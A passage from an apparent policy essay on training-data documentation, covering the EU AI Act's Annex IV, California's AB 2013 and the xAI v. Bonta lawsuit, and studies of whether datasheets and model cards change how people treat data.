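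Annex IV lists the technical documentation that the provider then has to prepare. It uses the word "datasheets" and covers the data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the data was selected, labelled and cleaned. This documentation is much closer than the public summary to the datasheet that Gebru and colleagues designed. But the provider prepares it for regulators, and a rejected job applicant has no general right to read it.

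These duties are not yet in force. An amendment to the Act in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. There are therefore no completed documents yet for testing whether compulsory datasheets are better than voluntary ones.

### California's twelve topics

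AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any generative AI system that Californians can use, paid or free, if the developer released or substantially changed it since the start of 2022. Developers have to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites. As PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) and Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, set out, the summary has to cover at least these topics:

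1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, in general ranges, with estimates for datasets that keep changing;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the datasets include material protected by copyright, trade mark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
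7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers;
9. any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose;
10. the period of collection, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law has no exemption for small companies or for models that anyone can download. It exempts systems used only for security and integrity, for operating aircraft, or for national defence when available only to federal bodies.

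California requires developers to address copyright and personal information directly, while the EU template mostly covers them through the type of source. However, California has no template and does not define "high-level", so a developer could answer the first topic with a list of 500 datasets or with one sentence about public websites.

The statute also sets no penalty of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects the state's Attorney General to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unlawful business practices. As of his January 2026 article, the Attorney General had not issued guidance or taken action against anyone. The state's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty, according to Popular AI.

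### What the developers published

OpenAI's document covers its systems together and dates the start of data collection to around 2018. It groups the data into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A reader cannot tell from these groups which sources went into which model, or whether "public material" includes a particular newspaper. xAI's document also uses broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material.

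Sokhansanj finds both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so", and doesn't think even Anthropic's gave away anything valuable. He points out that if the Attorney General accepts documents like these, developers will find it hard to argue that the law forces them to reveal secrets.

California can defend AB 2013 in court most easily by interpreting it so that developers can comply with a few general paragraphs, but this would make the law less useful. Outsiders would learn much more if the state required developers to name individual datasets, but the developers' legal objections would then be stronger.

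### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it published its own limited disclosure, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It then asked the federal district court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law until the case was over.

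Judge Jesus Bernal refused to grant the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI could sue, since it plainly did not want to disclose more and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But an injunction required xAI to show that it was likely to win, and he found that it had not done so on any of its three claims, which concerned trade secrets, free speech and vagueness.

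### The trade-secret objection

A trade secret is information that its owner has taken steps to protect and that is valuable because competitors do not know it. The US Supreme Court decided in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. xAI argues that its knowledge of how to choose and prepare data is an important part of its competitive advantage, and that publication would destroy the value of that knowledge. In its appeal, it adds that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

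The objection has some basis. If a developer had found an obscure archive that greatly improved its model's reasoning, a rival would pay well to learn the archive's name. AB 2013 also has no exception for trade secrets, whereas SB 53, another California law that covers the most advanced AI models, lets developers remove them from published documents.

Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too abstract. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Giving more detail could reveal the information xAI wants to protect, though courts can receive such evidence under seal.

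Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, separates two versions of xAI's claim. The bolder version is that California is seizing xAI's property outright, as if it were building a road across the company's land. Hattingh knows of no such claim that has succeeded for trade secrets. The claim would also require a direct connection between the secret and the disclosure. A developer with a clever method of filtering data, for example, can say that it filters its data without explaining how.

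The more conventional version is that the law damages the property so badly that it amounts to a taking. A court would weigh the economic harm, the public purpose of the law, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it. xAI's best argument is on the last point, because the law applies retroactively to models released since 2022, and the company cannot now withdraw from a market it has already entered. Hattingh replies that regulation of a new industry like AI was foreseeable, and that California already requires disclosures about products such as pesticides and cookware.

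### Compelled speech and vagueness

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The limits are stricter for some kinds of speech than for others, and the parties disagree about which of three tests applies.

| Test | What the state has to show | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law closely fitted to it | xAI |
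| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Judge Bernal applied it |
| *Zauderer* test | A factual, uncontroversial disclosure about a product that is reasonably justified and not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

xAI argues that the law singles out particular content and viewpoints, and notes that supporters hoped it would expose bias. Judge Bernal found that this language came from a trade union federation's advocacy, not from the statute or a legislator. He regarded the disclosures as probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. Even so, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, partly because the evidence on whether the law went too far was still thin.

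xAI also calls the law too vague to obey. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, the complaint asks whether a developer may simply give "the Internet" as a source or has to name sites such as the Library of Congress. The judge noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint, and found the record too undeveloped to decide. Yet xAI's example identifies the law's main practical weakness. A summary that named "the Internet" would be worthless to nearly every reader, and nothing in the twelve topics clearly rules it out.

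### Who would use the information

The complaint, as quoted in the National Law Review, describes customers as "far more interested in evaluating how an end-product performs" than in technical details of its data. This is probably true of most customers, but Judge Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information to evaluate a model.

In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit organisation, compares the disclosures to a list of ingredients. It mentions parents who want to know whether a chatbot's training data contained images of child abuse, artists who care whether developers paid for their work, and companies worried about legal liability. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) adds that removing certain data may be the best way to keep a model from helping people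 make biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so. Hattingh suggests that researchers could also use the information to judge whether a model had seen a test's questions before taking it.

These are reasonable uses, but most of them require more than a high-level summary. A parent would need the names of the image datasets, and a researcher would need to know whether the training data included a particular test. The supporters' strongest examples therefore depend on details that, according to their own argument to the court, the law does not require. Someone choosing a product could still learn a few useful things from a general summary, such as whether the developer trains on its users' data.

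Hattingh concedes to xAI that developers could serve some of the public interest by disclosing information only to regulators. This would protect trade secrets and might especially suit weapons research. It would do little for artists or journalists, who would have to trust the regulator to look for what concerns them.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, and the district judge paused his proceedings. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of its judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers still have to comply in the meantime.

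For now, the court is deciding only whether to suspend enforcement against xAI, but its reasoning could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' concern that a broad ruling on free speech could undermine disclosure rules in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten those rules less, because legislators could add an exception or a clearer definition.

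The court might also uphold only part of the law. In a ruling on California's climate rules, it let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked compulsory reporting of indirect emissions and financial risks (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). The facts of that case were different, but a similar split could require developers to report whether they use personal information while letting them withhold the names of their sources.

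### Can an illustrator find her drawing?

Suppose an illustrator in Lisbon drew a heron for a children's book in 2019. She posted the picture on her own website and a large art-sharing site, and a stock-image agency sells licences for it. An image generator now produces herons that look a lot like hers. Many people draw herons, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the generator was trained on her picture, and she reads the developer's two legal documents to find out.

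| How the developer may have obtained the drawing | EU summary | California document |
|---|---|---|
| A public image dataset | The dataset's name and a link, if it is one of the larger ones | Possibly the dataset's name, possibly only "public data" |
| A crawl of the art-sharing site | The site's domain, if it is among the top 10% | Possibly the site's name, possibly only "public data" |
| A crawl of her own website | Probably only a general description | Probably only "public data" |
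| A licence from the agency | That the developer licensed data | That the developer licensed data, and possibly from whom |
| An upload by a user of the generator | That the developer used its users' data | Possibly "user data" as a source |

A named public dataset is her best lead. If she can still download its index, she can search it for the web address of her picture. A match would show that the dataset included the picture, though the developer may have filtered it out before training. If the dataset is no longer available, as happened with Books3, she may have only its name.

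The art-sharing site is a weaker lead. If the summary listed its domain, she would learn that the developer collected a lot of material there, but not which of perhaps millions of pictures it took. Her own website, with a few dozen drawings, is very unlikely to be listed, so she could not tell from its absence whether the developer had used it.

The documents are more useful for ruling out possibilities. According to Bria AI's summary, the company used only licensed data, so if she were investigating Bria 3.2, she could skip the web crawls and write to her agency. A model trained only on text could not have learned from the drawing itself. If a developer stopped collecting data in 2018, she would not need to search later data. This assumes that the summaries are accurate and cover any earlier model on which the developer built. The SmolLM3 summary gave no details of the model that preceded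 it.

Neither law requires a searchable list of works. The search program for the ROOTS corpus shows that such a list is technically possible, at least for text. A commercial developer would object that a searchable list would expose its whole collection, but it could instead let people check one picture at a time and tell them only whether that picture was in the collection.

Her remaining option is to sue for copyright infringement and ask the court to order disclosure. A lawsuit can produce far more detail than either summary, but it costs far more and the answer may still be incomplete. In a 2026 case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge thought it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used so few.

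## Does documentation change how people treat data?

Advocates of datasheets and dataset cards hope that readers will notice problems in the data they would otherwise have missed, that they will then act differently, and that fewer people will come to harm as a result. Each step can fail to lead to the next. An engineer may learn from a datasheet that nobody in a set of photographs agreed to appear in it, and still use the photographs because the project is late. If the engineer refuses, a colleague may take over the work. The evidence is best on whether readers notice more problems and thinnest on whether fewer people are harmed.

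### What 23 engineers noticed

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help machine-learning engineers notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. She recruited 23 people through a meetup group, online forums and referrals. Their experience ranged from about a month to 15 years. She gave them all the same task from an invented client, a national chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to detect faces on its cameras and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. She also gave them 171 photographs of faces, chosen so that about 89% showed people who appeared white and 71% showed men.

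Boyd randomly assigned 11 of the engineers to receive a datasheet as well. She wrote it using Gebru and colleagues' questions, facts from the makers of the real dataset and some invented details. She disclosed that the source website's users were mostly white and male, and that the people in the photographs might not have consented to publication. She did not mention the risks of the client's plan, such as treating shoppers as suspects before they had done anything.

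The engineers worked on their own computers for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues. The table shows when each engineer first raised an ethical issue.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11 engineers) | Without a datasheet (12 engineers) |
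|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, during the task | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The result favours datasheets, but the groups were small. If datasheets had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. The engineer who never raised an issue was the only one who received a datasheet and did not read it. Leaving that person out would make the result look stronger but the comparison less fair, because people who ignore datasheets may be less interested in ethics to begin with.

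The recordings are better evidence that the document itself had an effect. Four of the seven engineers raised their first issue while reading it. Two of them realised, on reading the answer about confidentiality, that the people in the photographs might not have agreed. The other two began to suspect bias while reading technical details of how the makers had selected the images. Another engineer joked through much of the datasheet that none of it mattered for the task, but said "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" on reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it.

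A datasheet may add less when the problem is visible in the files. Five engineers with the datasheet and four without it brought up biased training data unprompted, although Boyd had explicitly described the imbalance in the datasheet. Anyone scrolling through the photographs could see that most of the faces were white, but not whether the people in them had consented.

Every engineer without a datasheet named an ethical issue at some point in the interview, so they knew about such issues. Boyd suggests that some may have thought these issues were irrelevant to the task, and that a datasheet signals that they are relevant. A manager could send the same signal by asking about ethical issues, which takes much less work than answering a datasheet's 57 questions. But Boyd warns that if the question comes up in every weekly meeting, people might eventually answer "no" out of habit.

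The setting probably made the problems easier to notice, because face recognition already had a bad reputation and the sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Boyd also did not compare how quickly the two groups recognised problems, because she found it hard to tell when someone had recognised one. Most importantly, her datasheet was unusually frank. Rondina and colleagues found that download pages rarely mention consent, so a typical page would have given the engineers much less to notice.

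### What they proposed to do

Boyd also recorded the engineers' plans. All four engineers who suggested finding a different dataset had received the datasheet. She thinks knowing more about the data's origins may have given them the confidence to reject it. But the one engineer who considered stopping the whole project had not received the datasheet, and neither had four of the six who wanted a person to check the software's decisions.

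Many engineers expressed concern about privacy and consent, but only two considered doing anything about it. They had more ideas about bias but disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted the people in the photographs to match the shops' customers, while others wanted equal numbers from each group. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, but one dropped the idea after realising that facial features differ too. An accurate entry on who is in a dataset doesn't help engineers decide which of these remedies is sensible.

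These were also only plans, made in an hour-long session for a $40 gift card, and no participant had to delay a product or disappoint a client. One participant told Boyd, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job." Engineers without that protection may notice as many problems but report fewer of them.

### Explaining training data to the public

Most people affected by an AI system will never read a datasheet written for engineers. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) turned some of the datasheet's questions into short explanations for the public, covering how the makers had collected the data, who was in it, its recommended uses and its known problems. They showed explanations for four systems to 27 people, about a third of whom had some training in machine learning. The systems for recommending bail decisions and recognising facial expressions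 had small, unbalanced datasets with known problems, while those for university admissions and speaker recognition had fairly balanced data.

Participants gave the systems with balanced data a median trust score of 31, compared with 26.5 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 42. For fairness, the medians were 22.5 and 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28. Beginners and people with machine-learning training gave similar ratings. Two thirds of the participants considered the demographic information the most influential part. One imagined a rejected applicant from India checking how many Indians were in the training data.

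Lay readers can apparently use such information, but the study cannot show how much it changed their views. The same two systems always had the flawed data, and people may distrust software that recommends bail decisions regardless of its data. Anik and Bunt also had no group that saw the systems without explanations, so the ratings do not show whether explanations raised or lowered trust overall.

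Five of the 27 participants said they trusted the systems more simply because explanations existed. Similarly, one of Boyd's engineers took the datasheet as a sign that somebody had already discussed the concerns about the data. That engineer still read it critically, but someone in a hurry might not have. People could then trust a bad dataset with a tidy datasheet more than a good dataset without one. *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2023) calls for research into such drawbacks.

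Readers' opinions of what is useful are also an uncertain guide to what a record should contain. In an earlier round of interviews with 17 people, participants understood the entries on a dataset's creators, funding and maintenance but rated them as not very useful, so Anik and Bunt removed them. But someone who later wanted a photograph deleted from the dataset would need those entries to find out whom to ask.

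### Better cards and download counts

It is harder to observe whether documentation changes what people do in their ordinary work. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this through downloads. They chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no model card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for them, which averaged about 600 words and 40 minutes' work. The team added 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the following week. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and used 92 similar models without new cards as controls.

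In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the control group did not change significantly. In the larger first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the control group. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and a general lull would have affected the control group too. They also acknowledge that the sample was small. Since the larger batch showed no effect, the experiment is only weak evidence that better cards increase downloads.

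More downloads would not necessarily mean more careful use, because a good warning can reduce downloads by deterring unsuitable users. The new cards' clear instructions for running the model may have attracted people while the warnings had no effect.

The experiment is about models, so its results apply only partly to datasets. Model cards and dataset cards appear on the same platform, and readers of either need to know what they are downloading. But a developer can often try a model in a few minutes and switch to another, while a researcher may have to use a particular dataset to compare results with earlier work, or because no other recordings exist in the language. A dataset card also has to cover the rights of the people in the data, and the files will still load if a developer ignores those rights.

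The evidence on dataset cards themselves is even weaker, because Yang and colleagues only used software to predict the effect of removing usage instructions. The cards in that test came from just 52 uploaders, so its predictions may partly reflect the habits of a few prolific people.

Users also don't seem to reward makers for information about risks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted governance-related terms in the documentation of the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face. The number of terms explained less than 1% of the variation in the models' popularity. Counting words is a crude measure of quality, and a relationship is harder to detect when every model in the sample is popular. Even so, these figures give makers little reason to expect that frank warnings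 will attract users.

### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Withdrawing a dataset is about the strongest signal its makers can send. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied what happened after such withdrawals. They analysed 946 papers that cited three datasets of faces or people, or datasets and models derived from them. The makers of two of the three, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in 2019 after outside investigators raised ethical concerns. MS-Celeb-1M is a collection of faces, and researchers used DukeMTMC to develop software for tracking people across several cameras.

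| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data after withdrawal | Still on two public archives | None found |
| Derived datasets still offering the original images | 5 | 2 |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |
| Official website | Filler text | Error message |
| Explanation | Microsoft told a journalist that the research challenge was over | A creator apologised for breaking research ethics rules, but not through official channels |

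The uses in the table include those of derived datasets. The full number of uses was probably several hundred, since the researchers examined only a fifth of the papers and could not find every derivative.

The makers published hardly any clear warnings, so these figures do not show that researchers ignored them. Visitors to the DukeMTMC website saw an error message, which could simply have meant that a server was down. Peng and colleagues also found that readers could not easily get from a paper's citation to a dataset's documentation, which often disappeared. The Linguistic Data Consortium does better by keeping the catalogue entry for its withdrawn newspaper corpus online with a notice. A notice that also gave the reason for withdrawal might have deterred some users of DukeMTMC, but the study could not test this.

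Use of MS-Celeb-1M may since have fallen. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports a December 2022 search that found four GitHub projects using it, compared with 21 in the earlier study. But the two teams may have searched differently, which could explain part of the difference.

The evidence on licences comes closer to testing what people do with terms they have read. MS-Celeb-1M's makers allowed only non-commercial research, but only three of the 21 GitHub repositories that offered models trained on it kept that restriction. Jewitt and colleagues later found a similar pattern across Hugging Face. Peng and colleagues also collected 14 online discussions in which people asked whether they could use such models commercially. According to one reply, almost everyone assumed that data licences did not apply to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient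 if they did". These people had noticed the terms, so a clearer licence field would not have been enough to change their behaviour. Peng and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and the legal position is uncertain, but the discussions show how someone can read a condition and find a reason to disregard it.

Similar problems arose with MegaFace, another collection of faces. The 2020 paper *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* reports that 69% of MegaFace's images had licences prohibiting commercial use, yet citations showed that companies had obtained the dataset. For sensitive data, the paper proposes that the makers review each request for access and refuse those that do not fit the dataset's purpose, which would give the stated purpose some force.

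Documentation also goes out of date. Researchers released Labeled Faces in the Wild, the third dataset in Peng and colleagues' study, in 2007 and presented it as diverse, because earlier collections consisted mostly of laboratory photographs. In 2019 they added a disclaimer that it was not diverse enough to show that a commercial product worked. By then the dataset had become a standard test, and Peng and colleagues found four commercial systems that advertised their results on it. Even a perfect datasheet in 2007 could hardly have covered these products, because they did not yet exist.

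It also could not have covered what other people would add. Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives of the three datasets and judged that 21 allowed new applications that raised ethical concerns, such as recognising people who wear masks. Seven had new labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness". Someone has to keep track of these changes, and the original makers may no longer be working on the datasets. In Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, Narayanan suggests that a shared research facility could do some of this work for the datasets it stores.

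### From use to harm

Less use would not necessarily mean less harm, because a single surveillance product could affect thousands of people, while a paper that tests a new method on DukeMTMC may affect nobody outside the laboratory. Peng and colleagues mostly studied published research, so they could not measure what companies and governments did with the data.

Several things have to happen before a datasheet leads to a safer outcome. One engineer in Boyd's experiment imagined the software wrongly identifying a jewellery-shop customer as a thief, and a police officer mistaking the man's wallet for a gun when the man reached for it. To prevent this, the engineer would have to notice the problem, persuade the client and find a remedy that worked. A more balanced set of photographs might reduce false matches for Black shoppers, but it might also make the client more willing to install the software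 everywhere, which would expose more people to the remaining errors.

Engineers may also disagree about which outcome is worse. Another engineer who had received the datasheet preferred to accept more false alarms, because missing a thief would cost the client more. Both engineers can learn from documentation that the data is unbalanced, but not how to weigh a stolen ring against a wrongful arrest.

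None of these studies followed a dataset from its documentation to its effects on people. The claim that documentation reduces harm therefore depends on a plausible sequence of events, and there is evidence only for the early steps.

### Reflection or boilerplate

Datasheets are also meant to make their writers reflect, but the interviews by Heger and colleagues suggest that the questions alone often fail to do this.

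One reason may be that people find it hard to state what they take for granted. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners for *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* and found that they often recorded their assumptions vaguely and dealt with them only once problems arose. Some documentation tools ask makers to list their assumptions, while datasheets approach them indirectly, through questions about each stage of the work. Mothilal and colleagues argue that neither method gives people much practical help.

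They recommend treating an assumption as a premise in an argument. For the radio calls from Mombasa, the team might write: "We assume that these 80 callers speak like other people on the coast, so a recogniser trained on the calls should work there." A reader who knows that most of the callers were over 50 can see the weak point. "The data may not be representative" would also be true, but it would not show where the recogniser was likely to fail. The interviews explain why such sentences are common, though they do not show that the new format would prevent them.

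Whether documentation changes how people treat data also depends on their training and their field's customs. According to *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), computer vision lacks a documented culture of reflecting on the values in its own work, and guidelines for making datasets generally do not help people state those values. If a team has never discussed why it sorted faces into two genders, adding a question to a form is unlikely to make it do so.

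Model cards provide some direct evidence of boilerplate. Of the 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues examined, 639 had a section on environmental impact, and a model-building tool appeared to have generated the text in 542 of those (85%). These entries don't show that the makers had thought about the subject, though the emissions figures may still be useful and Liang and colleagues welcome the practice. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often relied on general disclaimers, such as a warning that a model may generate harmful content, without describing any tests or failures. Cards from the same developer also tended to be similar, which may reflect copying or a house style.

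In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten model cards with 26 sets of guidelines. They found that developers concentrated on their models' capabilities and reliability, and largely overlooked fairness and users' autonomy. They suggest this may be because the original model card template had only a loosely defined section on ethical considerations, placed at the end.

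Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks*, objects that dataset makers have a conflict of interest when they document their own datasets, because they want reviewers to accept their paper and other people to adopt their work. One machine-learning expert interviewed by Anik and Bunt came close to confirming this by suggesting that explanations for users should perhaps leave out a dataset's problems, since people would complain about them whether or not the system was fair.

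Mohammad also argues that a document written after the work is finished comes too late for the most important question, whether to build the system at all. He proposes an "ethics sheet" for each type of task, such as recognising emotions, which teams would read before they start. His template lists 50 considerations, and one sheet could serve many teams. The sheet's writers would have no particular product to defend, though they might still have careers in the field. He gives reasons for the idea but does not test it, and teams could copy sentences from an ethics sheet as easily as from an old datasheet.

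### Documentation as a substitute for enforcement

The most serious objection to documentation is that it can replace enforced rules. A company could publish a complete and truthful datasheet for data it should never have collected, and cite the datasheet as proof that it acts responsibly. Customers and officials might accept this because checking a datasheet is easier than investigating a company.

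The people with the most at stake also seldom write the datasheet. In the Mombasa example, the university team would report what it paid the four students and how they transcribed the calls. The students might have added that they guessed at some coastal words, or that the pay did not cover the time needed to check them. The callers might object to the whole project, but a datasheet gives them no way to correct an entry or remove a call. More questions on the form would not help if the same team answered all of them.

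The history of MS-Celeb-1M supports part of this objection. Its licence prohibited redistribution, but copies continued to circulate after the makers withdrew the dataset. Chae and colleagues similarly argue that a model card can inform users but cannot bind them or determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. Developers can publish an acceptable use policy, which lists things that nobody may do with the model, but only 106 of the 500 popular models had one in their documentation. A standard permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 may override the policy because it grants broad rights. A request in a dataset card not to build surveillance software would have the same weakness if the licence allowed every use.

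Defenders of documentation can reply that nobody can enforce a rule without records. A regulator cannot act on a missing consent form if nobody wrote down where the data came from, and the woman who wrote to *Gazeti la Ziwa* about her illness cannot demand that a library remove her letter if she does not know the library has it. Chae and colleagues point out that US judges have generally been reluctant to hold people to linked terms they had no reason to know about. A developer who leaves the usage policy off the card therefore weakens any later case against someone who breaks it.

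This reply is right about records in general, but it doesn't show that datasheets lead to enforcement. Peng and colleagues credit the withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC to outsiders, Harvey and Laplace, who investigated how the makers had collected the images and how others were using them. Unlike the makers, these investigators had no reason to present the datasets favourably. The makers still withdrew the data voluntarily, and nobody could recall existing copies.

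Documentation is more likely to change behaviour when somebody reads it and has the power to refuse a request or a paper. This could be a custodian who approves each request, a host bound by agreements such as those Jernite and colleagues proposed, or a conference organiser. Peng and colleagues want dataset makers, users, conference committees and the wider research community to share the responsibility. Drawing on proposals that journals make authors check their references for retracted papers, they suggest similar measures for withdrawn datasets. Such a check would take a few minutes if every withdrawn dataset kept a public page with the date and reason for its withdrawal, but an author who looked up MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC would have found filler text and an error message.
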